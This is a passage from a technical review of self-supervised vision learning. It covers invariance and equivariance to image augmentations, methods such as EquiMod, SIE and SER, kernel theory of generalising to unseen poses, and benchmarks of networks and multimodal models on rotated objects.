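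Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, separated the two explanations at a much larger scale. They trained DINOv2, a self-supervised vision model from Meta, with four set-ups:

- "Original" recolours and blurs each view independently.
- "Shared" applies identical colour changes and blur to all views of an image, which adds variety to the data without pressure to ignore those changes.
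- "Crop + Resize" uses only crops of varying scale.
- "Crop" uses only crops at a fixed scale.

All four set-ups also hid random patches of the images. The gap in ImageNet accuracy between "Original" and "Shared" shrank from 1.3 points with about 1 million training images to 0.4 points with about 140 million. At the larger size, the four set-ups reached accuracies of 84.4%, 84.0%, 83.5% and 83.4%. Much of the benefit of alterations at small scale therefore came from extra variety in the training images, which a very large dataset already has.

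Their species results qualify the case against colour invariance. On iNaturalist, the network trained on 140 million images scored 73.6% with both "Original" and "Shared", and 71.4% with "Crop". Training the network to ignore colour changes did no measurable harm there, while removing those changes lowered the score by 2.2 percentage points.

The alterations sometimes reduce accuracy on tasks further from the training data. Networks trained on the larger version of ImageNet, which has about 22,000 classes, were more accurate with "Crop" than with "Original" on traffic signs (85.1% against 80.3%) and on satellite images rated for fire risk (60.9% against 59.0%), but less accurate on company logos (76.9% against 80.1%).

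### How invariant the trained networks are

Networks trained to ignore changes are only partly invariant. Moutakanni and colleagues measured the average similarity between the features of 16 altered copies of one image, where 1 would be perfect invariance, and found 0.69 with "Original" and 0.56 with "Crop". Dangovski and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between two views of a CIFAR-10 image. In the rotation test of Xiao and colleagues, the network trained to ignore quarter-turns still identified 43.3% of them.

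One reason is that the loss applies to the output of the projection head, so the head can remove information such as colour while the encoder before it keeps some. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) credits the head with preventing perfect invariance and improving performance on tasks that are not entirely invariant. Zhang and Ma gave the head the settings of the colour change as an extra input, so that the encoder did not need to remove colour itself.

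Recent measurements also show a partial loss of information in widely used models. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the features of 47 vision models reveal how a photograph was processed. Features from models trained to match images with captions, such as CLIP, often predicted which of six JPEG compression settings had been used with over 80% accuracy. Features from self-supervised models generally did worst, though still better than chance. A CLIP-type model kept much less of this information when Ramos and colleagues added DINOv2's colour changes and blur to its training.

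In this case, the lost information was mostly a nuisance. In one test, models had to match a photograph of an object to another of the same object taken with a different type of camera. Some models that were almost perfect at this fell below 85% when the other photographs in the database came from the same type of camera as the query. Models trained on captions were affected most.

Training gives no such protection against changes outside the list of alterations. DINOv2's list contains no quarter-turns. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), the similarity between the features of an image and its rotated copy fell as the angle increased for every model tested, and fastest for DINOv2. DINOv2's features are not equivariant either. In *What DINO saw* (2026), a linear classifier labelled each part of an image from these features. Its overlap score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.762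 on normal images and 0.456 when the images were turned by 90 degrees and the features were turned back before classification.

Features can change a lot under rotation and still be poor predictors of the rotation. In a 2025 comparison, *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation*, DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo predicted rotations worse than MAE and I-JEPA, which learn by filling in missing parts of images. MAE and I-JEPA did no better than the others on tasks that require invariance, and some of their advantage on rotations may come from larger networks and more data.

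The information can also disappear late in the network. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) tested features from every layer of several models. On problems involving text, all the models kept the relevant information in earlier layers, but only CLIP and DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, kept it in the final ones. Using an earlier layer may recover some of what the final features lack.

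Moummad, Zaher and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the original worry about colour. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations*, they trained SimCLR on 213,550 photographs of 4,271 plant species and classified new photographs by their nearest neighbours.

| Alterations | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Crops and horizontal flips only | 3.70 |
| Plus recolouring, greyscale, blur and solarisation (inverting bright pixels) | 9.70 |
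| The same without solarisation | 9.96 |
| Crops, flips, recolouring, fewer colour levels, and rotating or stretching | 10.35 |
| The same plus greyscale | 9.83 |
| The same plus blur | 8.76 |

Greyscale and blur remove colour and fine texture, which botanists use to tell species apart. Adding either one to the best set of augmentations lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points, while using only crops and flips lowered it by more than six.

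## Can one model learn invariant and equivariant features together?

If the same features satisfied both definitions exactly, f(gx) would equal both f(x) and ρ(g)f(x), so ρ(g) would leave every feature vector unchanged and the features would be invariant. A network that needs both kinds of features therefore has to keep them separate. Designers have given each kind its own small network on top of a shared encoder, its own part of the feature vector, or its own layer.

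### Predicting one view's features from another's

Devillers and Lefort (2022), in *EquiMod*, added a second projection head, with its own loss, to existing methods that pull two views of a photograph together. In this head, let z₀ be the vector for the unaltered photograph and z the vector for an altered view. A small predictor network receives z₀ and a list of numbers describing the alteration, such as the position of the crop and the change in brightness. It outputs ẑ, a prediction of z. The loss for one view is

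−log [ exp(sim(z, ẑ)/τ) / sum over k of exp(sim(z, z_k)/τ) ],

where sim is the cosine similarity and the z_k are vectors for views of other photographs. The total loss is the original one plus this one, with equal weights.

This addition raised linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.0% to 92.8% for SimCLR and from 86.9% to 88.9% for Barlow Twins. On ImageNet, it raised SimCLR's accuracy from 71.6% to 72.3%. It also helped BYOL, which trains a network to match a slowly updated copy of itself, after 100 and 300 passes through the data, but after 1,000 passes it lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 73.2%.

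The new loss has an unwanted solution in which z is the same for every alteration and the predictor returns its input unchanged. The prediction is then perfect, but the features contain nothing about the alteration. Devillers and Lefort checked for this by measuring sim(z, ẑ) − sim(z, z₀), which is zero if the predictor does nothing. On ImageNet the difference was large for colour changes, moderate for crops and blur, and small for horizontal flips and greyscale, so the network had become sensitive to some alterations and nearly invariant to others.

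Garrido and colleagues found a complete collapse when the transformations were rotations of 3D objects. Their test used a linear predictor, which computes

ẑ = Az + Bg,

where g is the list of four numbers that describes the rotation. After training, B was zero and A was close to the identity, so the predictor ignored the rotation. They explain that matching the two views is easier than learning equivariant features.

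The form of the predictor may also contribute. The term Bg adds the same offset to the features of every object, but a rotation moves different vectors by different amounts. For example, a quarter-turn changes the arrow (1,0) by (−1,1) and the arrow (0,1) by (−1,−1). An offset may approximate a change of brightness better, which could explain why the EquiMod predictor did learn something about colour.

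### Splitting the feature vector

Garrido and colleagues replaced this predictor with ẑ = M(g)z, where the rotation g determines the whole matrix. Each entry of M(g) is a weighted sum of the four numbers in g, with no constant term. No such sum equals 1 for every rotation, so M(g) cannot always be the identity.

Their method, SIE (Split Invariant Equivariant), also divides the encoder's 512 features into two halves, each with its own projection head. Let u and v be the outputs of the invariant and equivariant heads for one view, and u′ and v′ those for a second view, rotated by g relative to the first. The loss is

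L = 10‖u − u′‖² + 4.5‖M(g)v − v′‖² + regulariser.

The regulariser penalises any output that varies too little across images, which prevents constant features. It also penalises correlations between outputs, including those between the two halves, which discourages the halves from storing the same information.

They tested the features on 3DIEBench, their dataset of rendered objects, with rotations of up to 90 degrees in either direction about each axis. A linear classifier identified the object from the features, and a small network estimated the rotation between two views from the features of both. The table gives the rotation score as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. SIE is based on VICReg, a self-supervised method. AugSelf is SimCLR with an added network that predicts the rotation between two views.

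| Method | Object class (%) | Rotation (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one network per task | 87.5 | 0.76 |
| VICReg | 84.7 | 0.41 |
| SimCLR | 86.7 | 0.50 |
| AugSelf | 85.1 | 0.75 |
| EquiMod, original predictor | 87.2 | 0.47 |
| EquiMod, matrix predictor | 87.2 | 0.60 |
| SIE, all features | 82.9 | 0.73 |
| SIE, invariant half | 82.1 | 0.23 |
| SIE, equivariant half | 80.3 | 0.73 |

With its original predictor, EquiMod retained no more information about rotation than SimCLR, as one would expect after a collapse. The matrix predictor raised EquiMod's rotation score without lowering its classification accuracy. SIE came close to the supervised network on rotation, but its classification accuracy was 1.8 points lower than VICReg's.

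The split accounts for only part of SIE's gain. When Garrido and colleagues used the same matrix predictor but applied both losses to the whole vector, the rotation score was 0.67 and accuracy was 84.1%. Splitting the vector therefore raised the rotation score by 0.06 and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

AugSelf beat SIE on both tests, though it had an advantage on the rotation test because it was trained on the same task. Unlike AugSelf, SIE can predict the features of a rotated object, with moderate success. For new objects, its predicted features were closest to those of the correct view, out of 50 views, in 30% of cases, compared with 5% for EquiMod with the matrix predictor and 2% by chance.

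SIE keeps information only about the transformations that its designers include. When it was trained on rotation alone, its features predicted the colours of the floor and the light with an R² of 0.07. Adding colour changes to the equivariant half raised this to 0.98, but lowered the rotation score to 0.67 and classification accuracy to 80.9%. The learned rule was also unreliable at angles beyond the training range. It gave reasonable results for a table, but for a car the results stayed at the largest training angle. This is a disadvantage compared with equivariance built into the architecture.

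### How capable should the predictor be?

Garrido, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Leveraging World Models in Visual Representation Learning*, studied how the strength of the predictor affects the encoder. They called their system Image World Models. It starts with a cropped and recoloured photograph, y. A second version, x, has further colour changes, sometimes greyscale, blur or solarisation, and several hidden rectangles. The encoder f processes what remains of x, and the predictor p then estimates the features of y in the hidden patches. The loss is

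L = sum over hidden patches i of ‖p(f(x), a)ᵢ − f̄(y)ᵢ‖².

Here a describes how to get from x back to y, and f̄ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which prevents the features from becoming constant. The method has no separate invariance loss, because filling in missing patches already requires the network to learn what the picture shows.

To test whether the predictor had learned the alterations, the researchers had it predict the features of an altered image, then ranked 256 altered versions by their closeness to the prediction. The score is the average of one divided by the rank of the correct version, so 1 is perfect. Without the transformation a as input, the score was 0.00. With it, a 12-layer predictor scored 0.09 and an 18-layer one scored 0.79 on the same alterations, but stronger colour changes raised the 12-layer score to 0.81. A predictor can therefore collapse to invariance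 even when it receives the transformation, if it is too small or the alterations are too weak.

The researchers called versions with a weak predictor "invariant" and versions with a strong predictor "equivariant". They used "equivariant" loosely, since the alterations do not form a group. The table compares a 12-layer invariant version with an 18-layer equivariant one. An attentive probe is a small classifier that learns how to combine the features of different patches. Fine-tuning means continuing to train part of the network on the new task. Segmentation, tested here on the ADE20k dataset, assigns a label to every pixel.

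| Test | Invariant | Equivariant |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear probe (%) | 74.5 | 67.5 |
| ImageNet, attentive probe (%) | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned encoder (%) | 83.3 | 82.9 |
| ImageNet, frozen encoder and fine-tuned predictor (%) | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| ImageNet, both fine-tuned (%) | 82.7 | 84.4 |
| Segmentation, fine-tuned encoder | 45.6 | 44.2 |
| Segmentation, fine-tuned predictor | 45.7 | 46.8 |
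| Segmentation, both fine-tuned | 46.5 | 47.0 |

The invariant version did better whenever the encoder was tested without the predictor, and the equivariant version did better whenever the predictor was kept. The researchers attribute this to the predictor's strength. A weak predictor can't reproduce the effect of a colour change, so the encoder reduces the loss by dropping colour. A strong predictor can, so the encoder may keep colour, but object class is then harder for a linear classifier to extract.

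Some of the equivariant version's advantage may come from its larger predictor. With an untrained predictor on top of the frozen encoder, the equivariant version scored 81.5% on ImageNet and the invariant one 80.5%. Using the trained predictor added 1.8 points for the equivariant version and 0.8 for the invariant one.

### Why predicting a rotation can teach object class

The equivariant half of SIE identified 80.3% of objects, although the program had chosen each rotation independently of the object. *Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024; a different group from the one that derived error bounds for invariant models) explains this with a statistical effect called explaining away, in which two independent causes become dependent once their common effect is known. For example, rain and a damaged road are independent, but both can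 cause accidents. Once an accident has happened, learning that it was raining makes a damaged road less likely.

Here the causes are the object's class and the rotation, and the effect is the rotated picture. Suppose half the pictures show fir trees, which are narrow at the top, and half show ice-cream cones, which are narrow at the bottom. The program turns half of each upside down. If a network's features record only where the narrow end is, it can't predict the rotation better than chance, because a narrow end at the top means either an upright tree or an inverted cone. If the features also record the class, the network can determine the rotation. Learning to tell trees from cones by their texture therefore reduces its error on the rotation task.

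Let A be the transformation, C the class and Z the features. The benefit of knowing the class is

I(A;C|Z) = H(A|Z) − H(A|Z,C),

where H is the remaining uncertainty about A. In the example, the first term is one bit and the second is zero. Wang and colleagues prove that the benefit is positive for almost every probability distribution with this causal structure. It may still be very small, and it disappears once the features determine the class.

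They tested the argument by changing how much class information the features contained. Adding a classification loss made rotation prediction slightly more accurate, while training the encoder to make classification fail reduced rotation accuracy by a larger margin.

They also prove that even perfect sensitivity to a transformation can be useless for classification. Suppose the program leaves the picture unchanged and attaches the transformation's label to it, so that the input is X = [picture, A]. A linear encoder that copies A and ignores the picture predicts the transformation perfectly. But the program chose A independently of the picture, so the features contain no information about the class, and a classifier can only guess. Exactly equivariant features can also be useless for classification, as in the earlier example of the position of the ring's largest value.

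Wang and colleagues then trained a separate network on CIFAR-10 to predict each of seven transformations, with no contrastive loss. A linear probe on a randomly initialised encoder classified 34% of the images correctly. Training to predict quarter-turns or vertical flips raised this to more than 60%. Predicting horizontal flips, greyscale, blur, colour inversion or the arrangement of four shuffled tiles gave no significant gain.

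How well a network learned to predict the transformation did not explain the differences. Greyscale was so easy to detect that the training loss fell almost to zero, so the network could do the task without learning about objects. Horizontal flips and blur remained hard to predict, and adding class labels barely helped. A useful transformation, such as a quarter-turn, must be hard to detect without knowing the class and easier to detect with it.

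This account doesn't explain why predicting blur, inversion or shuffled tiles helped when Dangovski and colleagues combined it with contrastive training. Perhaps these tasks, which teach little about object class by themselves, make the encoder keep details that the contrastive loss would otherwise remove.

The architecture also affects how much a network learns from predicting rotations. When Wang and colleagues trained networks to predict quarter-turns of cropped and flipped images, an ordinary network reached 57.3% accuracy on object class. A network of similar size with built-in equivariance to quarter-turns reached 82.5%, not far below SimCLR's 89.5%.

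### Shared and separate heads

If class and transformation help to predict each other, two separate projection heads must both learn the information they share. *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (Jeon, Jang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a photograph of the Moon that seems to show a crater one way up and a dome the other. Knowing whether it is a crater or a dome reveals where the light comes from, and vice versa.

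Their method, STAR, has two versions. The simpler one adds a third head, E_sh, whose output contributes to both tasks. If h is the encoder's output, then

z_inv = E_inv(h) + E_sh(h) and z_eq = E_eq(h) + E_sh(h).

The second version has a common pool of heads and mixes their outputs with weights that depend on the task and the image:

z_inv = sum over k of s_k E_k(h) and z_eq = sum over k of t_k E_k(h).

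The weights s_k sum to 1 for each image, as do the weights t_k. Training uses SimCLR's loss on z_inv and a contrastive prediction loss on z_eq, much as in EquiMod. The predictor outputs a change to add to the original vector.

Jeon and colleagues compared the methods by training linear classifiers on 11 other image datasets. The table gives the average accuracy (%) for a larger network trained on 100 ImageNet classes and a smaller one trained on STL10, another collection of photographs.

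| Method | Trained on ImageNet classes | Trained on STL10 |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 68.4 | 45.6 |
| EquiMod | 69.7 | 49.5 |
| STAR, one shared head | 70.9 | 51.5 |
| STAR, weighted pool of heads | 71.2 | 53.1 |

The gain over SimCLR was especially large for flowers, where the smaller network's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 74.0%. Accuracy on the ImageNet classes was 84.8%, the same as for EquiMod. In object detection, the score rose from 48.5 to 48.9, a difference similar to the variation between runs.

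In a version with eight heads, the heads specialised as intended, with five serving mainly the invariance task, two mainly the equivariance task, and one both about equally. Jeon and colleagues attribute the better accuracy to less duplication between heads. Their evidence is that adding heads lowered the correlation between them and raised accuracy. But adding heads also enlarged the projection module, which could account for some of the improvement, even though researchers discard the heads after training.

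### Applying the losses at different layers

The designs so far apply the equivariance loss to the encoder's final output, either directly or through a head. Lee and colleagues tested whether applying it at another layer would be better. They trained a 12-layer Vision Transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and processes them layer by layer. They kept the invariance loss, taken from a later version of MoCo called MoCo-v3, at the end of the network.

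Their method, SER (Soft Equivariance Regularization), uses transformations with a known effect on the grid of patches: quarter-turns, horizontal flips and changes of scale. It leaves out crops, which do not form a group. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The program sets aside 1% of the images in each batch and makes two views of each without cropping, using transformations g₁ and g₂. The other images receive MoCo's usual alterations.
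2. At the chosen layer, the program applies g = g₂g₁⁻¹ to the grid of features from the first view. A quarter-turn or flip moves the patches' vectors to new positions, and a change of scale resamples the grid.
3. A contrastive loss pulls each vector towards the one at the same position in the second view's grid, and pushes it away from vectors of other images.

The total loss is the invariance loss on all images plus λ times this equivariance loss. The rule for moving features is fixed, so no predictor can learn to ignore the transformation. A grid with the same vector in every position would still satisfy the rule, but a probe on the final features identified 96.6% of quarter-turns, so training did not produce such a grid.

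Lee and colleagues moved the equivariance loss to different layers and measured linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet. They also measured equivariance at the final layer as the cosine similarity between the transformed features of an image and the features of the transformed image.

| Layer with equivariance loss | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Rotation score | Flip score | Scale score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
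| None (MoCo-v3) | 68.44 | 0.804 | 0.870 | 0.945 |
| 3 | 69.28 | 0.840 | 0.881 | 0.945 |
| 9 | 68.72 | 0.888 | 0.886 | 0.957 |
| 12 (final) | 68.18 | 0.924 | 0.892 | 0.957 |

Moving the loss towards the output made the final features more equivariant but less useful for classification. Applying the loss at layer 3 improved accuracy by 0.84 points over MoCo-v3 alone, but applying it at the final layer reduced accuracy below that baseline. These differences are small, but much larger than the variation between the three training runs (at most 0.07 points).

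The equivariance loss produced only part of the gain at layer 3. With the same images and architecture but the loss turned off (λ = 0), accuracy was 68.82%, so the altered training set-up accounts for 0.38 points and the loss for the remaining 0.46. Moving the extra losses of earlier methods from the final layer to layer 3 also raised accuracy, from 68.95% to 69.51% for EquiMod and from 67.55% to 68.23% for AugSelf.

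SER improved other scores too:

- On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions to the test images, average accuracy rose from 39.47% to 40.58%.
- On ImageNet-P, which applies small perturbations such as tilts and shifts, it rose from 63.91% to 65.13%.
- In object detection on the COCO dataset, with the encoder frozen, average precision rose from 22.5 to 24.2. AugSelf reached only 19.7.

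Gains on ImageNet were smaller with other invariance losses, at 0.26 points for DINO and 0.68 for Barlow Twins.

The trade-off at the final layer does not always occur. In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) measured how well a linear map could relate the features of an image to those of a shifted, rotated and rescaled copy. In an ordinary classification network, this equivariance score was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while an invariance score rose from 0.11 to 0.34. Training with augmented images raised both scores in the deepest layer, equivariance from 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from 0.28 to 0.41. However, the augmentations were of the same kind as the test transformations, and a linear map is a looser requirement than SER's fixed rule. The fall in equivariance with depth still suggests why an early layer suits SER, since features there follow the layout of the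 image more closely.

SER's gain also depends on its settings. Using 2% of each batch instead of 1% lowered accuracy to 68.30%, below MoCo-v3 alone, and setting the equivariance loss's λ to 5 or more gave slightly worse results than setting it to 0. Scaling produced most of the benefit, with accuracy at 69.12% when it was the only transformation and 68.67% with flips only.

The method also needs a known rule for rearranging the patches, so Lee and colleagues expect it to be hard to extend to text or audio. The rotations in 3DIEBench have no such rule, because turning a chair in three dimensions reveals parts that the first picture doesn't show, and rearranging that picture's patches can't supply them. In such cases a network has to learn how the features change, as SIE does.

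## Do ordinary networks infer transformations they have not seen?

The training methods above rely on a designer who knows which transformation produced each view, but an ordinary classifier receives only pictures and labels. It could still learn from some classes that rotation does not change an object's class, and apply that to a class it has seen in only a few poses. Children seem to do something similar. They see their toys from all sides and heavy furniture from only a few, yet still recognise a sofa from an unfamiliar angle.

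### A digit with one pose missing

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested this on MNIST digits. They made several copies of each image, rotated in equal steps through a full circle, and removed the upright copies of one class, such as the fives, from the training set. They then tested the network on the upright fives and on a random tenth of the remaining images, whose combinations of digit and pose did occur in training.

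They repeated this with each of the ten digits as the incomplete class and with three architectures: a small convolutional network, a small Vision Transformer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. With eight rotations, all three did about as well on the random tenth as on the training images, but considerably worse on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, even though small networks sometimes "grok" a rule, meaning that their test accuracy jumps long after they have fitted the training data.

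Accuracy on the missing pose rose gradually with more rotations in training, and the networks succeeded once the steps between rotations were small enough. With eight rotations, the nearest training poses are 45 degrees from the missing one, and with 36 they would be 10 degrees away. A network that had inferred the rule from the nine complete classes should not need training poses so close to the missing one.

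The test is slightly unfair because nines look like inverted sixes, which are in the training set. This can lower the average over the ten digits by at most 20 points.

### Predicting a label from similar inputs

Perin and Deny explain the failure with kernels. A kernel is a function k(x,x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression uses it to predict the label of a new input from the labels of the training inputs, mostly the similar ones, with a correction for training inputs that resemble each other. In the limit of infinitely many units per layer, a network trained on squared error provably makes the same predictions as kernel regression, on average over its random starting weights. The architecture determines the kernel, known as the neural tangent kernel, and training does not change it.

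Take one object from class A, with label +1, and one from class B, with label −1, each in an upright and an inverted pose. List the four images in the order A upright, B upright, A inverted, B inverted. Suppose that each image has similarity 1 to itself, b to the other pose of the same object, and a to both images of the other object. The table of similarities is then

| | A upright | B upright | A inverted | B inverted |
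|---|---|---|---|---|
| A upright | 1 | a | b | a |
| B upright | a | 1 | a | b |
| A inverted | b | a | 1 | a |
| B inverted | a | b | a | 1 |

The matrix is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted by one cell, as on the ring. This pattern arises because, for an MLP, the similarity of two images depends only on their lengths and dot product, and rotating both images by the same angle preserves these.

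The Fourier transform of the first row, with the same formulas as for the ring, gives

- F₀ = 1 + 2a + b
- F₁ = F₃ = 1 − b
- F₂ = 1 − 2a + b.

Now remove one image and predict its label from the other three. Perin and Deny prove that the prediction is the true label multiplied by 1 − E, where

E = (1/F₂) / (average of 1/F over all four coefficients).

With more poses, the formula is the same, except that F₂ becomes the coefficient for the pattern that alternates between the two classes. The classification is correct if E is below 1, because the prediction then has the right sign, and wrong if E is above 1.

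| Similarity to other class (a) | Similarity to own class in other pose (b) | F₀ | F₁ and F₃ | F₂ | E | Prediction (true label +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

In the first row, the image resembles the other object more than it resembles its own inverted copy, and the prediction is wrong. This can easily happen with digits. Perin and Deny point out that an inverted 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4. In the second row, the classes are less alike, which raises F₂ and corrects the prediction. In the third row, the two poses are instead more alike, as happens when poses are closely spaced. F₁ is then small, so 1/F₁ dominates the average and E falls.

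If b is 1, the kernel can't distinguish the poses. F₁ and E are both zero, and the prediction is exact. This is the case for a network with the right invariance built in. Perin and Deny prove it for image shifts and a convolutional network that averages its features over all positions before classifying. A convolutional network that ends in a fully connected layer has no such guarantee, even for shifts, and generalised poorly to missing shifts in their tests.

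### How far the theory reaches

Pairs of real digits rarely have the regular similarities of the example, so Perin and Deny average the similarity matrix along its diagonals to make it circulant. They acknowledge having no prior justification for this, but for an MLP the resulting error closely followed the exact error of kernel regression across many pairs of digits. It also agreed qualitatively with the errors of trained networks of ordinary width.

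For the full ten-class task, they averaged the theory's errors over pairs of images from different classes, using 13 images per class to limit the computation. The predicted accuracy rose with the number of rotations much as a trained MLP's accuracy did. The theory predicts this trend better than it predicts the size of the errors.

On this account, ordinary networks recognise a missing pose by interpolating between poses that look similar to them. This works when the poses are close together and the classes are far apart, but seeing other classes in every pose does not teach them a general rule about rotation. The results in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (Dinh and Deny, 2026) are consistent with this account. An ordinary network trained on digits rotated by up to 72 degrees lost accuracy sharply at larger angles, while the accuracy of versions with a rule for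 how their features rotate stayed nearly constant.

Convolutional networks that average over positions fit the account less well. They made very small errors on missing rotations, although their design does not make them invariant to rotation. Perin and Deny speculate that these networks pick up local patterns shared by all rotated copies of a digit. A version whose filters did not overlap failed on some pairs of digits. Similarity therefore has to be measured with the network's own kernel, and it may differ a lot from similarity between pixels.

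The assumption of infinite width is a more serious limit. To infer a symmetry from the nine complete classes, a network would have to change its measure of similarity during training so that it treated rotated copies of any digit as similar. An infinitely wide network of this kind can't do that because its measure of similarity, the kernel, is fixed. The theory therefore rules out this ability by assumption, and the evidence that real networks lack it comes from experiments with small networks and simple digits. Perin and Deny accept that other datasets, deeper networks or other ways of setting the initial weights might give a different result.

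### When training includes every transformation

A designer who knows the symmetry can use data augmentation to add the transformations missing from the training data. The network may then be invariant in general, or only on inputs like those in the training set.

Gerken and Kessel (2024) prove in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* that an infinitely large ensemble of infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant if the training set contains every transformed copy of each example. An ensemble averages the predictions of many networks trained from different random starting weights. On the ring, for example, suppose the training set contains all four shifts of (3,1,2,0) with the same label, and the dot product measures similarity. The new input (1,0,0,0) has similarities 3, 0, 2 and 1 to the four copies. Its shifted version, (0,1,0,0), has similarities 1, 3, 0 and 2, which are the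 same numbers in a different order. Since the copies share a label, kernel regression gives them equal weight, and the prediction is the same for both inputs.

The argument assumes nothing about the new input, so the result holds even for inputs unlike any in the training set. It also holds at every stage of training. The argument fails if one copy is missing, as in Perin and Deny's test, because transforming the input then no longer just reorders the similarities. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the result to networks of finite width and to random augmentation.

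Single networks in the ensemble are not equivariant. Gerken and Kessel trained networks to predict the energy of a five-by-five grid of magnetic spins, which stays the same when the grid is rotated by 90 degrees. On random inputs far from the training data, single networks' predictions varied across the four orientations by 82% of a typical energy. The predictions of large ensembles of wide networks varied by about 0.8%.

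They also trained image classifiers on rotated pictures of clothes and tested them on handwritten digits. The table shows the average number of rotated copies of a digit that received the same answer as the unrotated one.

| Method | 4 rotations | 8 rotations | 16 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, augmentation | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
| 100 networks, augmentation | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
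| Equivariant network | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |
| Canonicalisation | 4.00 | 7.45 | 12.41 |

The last two methods fall short at 8 and 16 rotations because of pixel-grid errors. The ensemble matches the equivariant network at those rotations, but it requires training 100 networks. The scores measure only consistency. Every answer in this test is wrong, because the images are digits and the possible answers are types of clothing, so an ensemble can score well by giving the same wrong answer in all 16 poses.

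In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) trained small MLPs on the digits 0 to 8 in four orientations. They compared three versions: one with built-in invariance, one with augmentation only, and one with augmentation and a penalty on differences between an image's scores (the raw class outputs before conversion to probabilities) in different orientations. They also computed which pixels most influenced each answer, rotated these maps back to a common orientation and measured their similarity. A similarity of 1 means that the network used the same parts of the digit in every orientation.

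| Version | Accuracy (%) | Change in scores under rotation | Similarity of influential pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in invariance | 94.6 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 94.0 | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

Augmentation nearly matched built-in invariance in accuracy, but the augmented network learned largely separate features for each orientation. The four versions of one digit could lie far apart in its feature space as long as they stayed within the region for their class.

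When Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothes, the invariance learned from augmentation deteriorated rapidly, even with slight blending, while the other two versions remained nearly invariant. The version with built-in invariance also kept more of its accuracy.

The penalty achieved invariance but lowered accuracy by 6.7 points. Moskalev and colleagues attribute this drop to a loss of sensitivity to all kinds of changes, which they measured in the trained networks. Their proof is weaker, because it covers a network with a single linear layer and shows only that the penalty never increases the network's maximum sensitivity.

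These findings agree with those of Gerken and Kessel, whose single networks also were not invariant on unfamiliar inputs. Augmentation teaches one network to give consistent answers near its training data, and averaging many such networks extends that consistency farther from that data. More data may also narrow the gap. Duan and Montúfar note that, in some experiments, nonlinear networks learned invariance from augmentation when they had enough augmented data.

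### Large models and unusual poses

Most objects in photographs are upright, so many poses are missing from them. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of object upright and in random orientations, without backgrounds. People and models chose between two names for each image, so guessing would score 50%.

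| Viewer | Upright (%) | Unusual poses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |

The best of the five vision networks was trained on 3.6 billion images but reached only 70.1% accuracy on unusual poses. All five recognised at least 91% of objects tilted by only 10 degrees, so the artificial look of the images was not the main problem.

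The selection of images exaggerates the gap somewhat. Ollikka and colleagues used another network, EfficientNet, to choose the poses and the wrong answers, and it had misclassified almost half of the unusual poses. On the poses EfficientNet got right, the five networks averaged 80.0%, while people were nearly perfect.

People needed time to do well, which suggests that they process an image further when an object looks unfamiliar. With only 40 milliseconds they scored about as low as the networks, but they got different images wrong. The networks tended to rely on details. For example, they called a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognised its overall shape even at a glance.

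Gemini's result shows that large models can recognise objects in unusual poses, but not that they infer symmetries, because nobody outside Google knows which poses its training data contained. Perin and Deny could withhold one pose completely from training, which is impossible for a model trained on billions of images. Augmentation with in-plane rotations doesn't solve the problem either. Ollikka and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained this way coped well with pictures rotated in the plane but still struggled with objects rotated in depth.

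Recent tests of models that combine images and text concern a different ability, judging an object's orientation. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2026) tested 24 such models and found that most did poorly, especially on detailed questions. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models pairs of photographs of the same object, which in some pairs had been turned about its vertical axis. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, was 97.9% accurate at detecting whether the object had turned, but 40.3% accurate at judging whether the turn was less than, equal to or more than 90 degrees. On that second task, guessing would score 33.3%, and people scored 93.3%.

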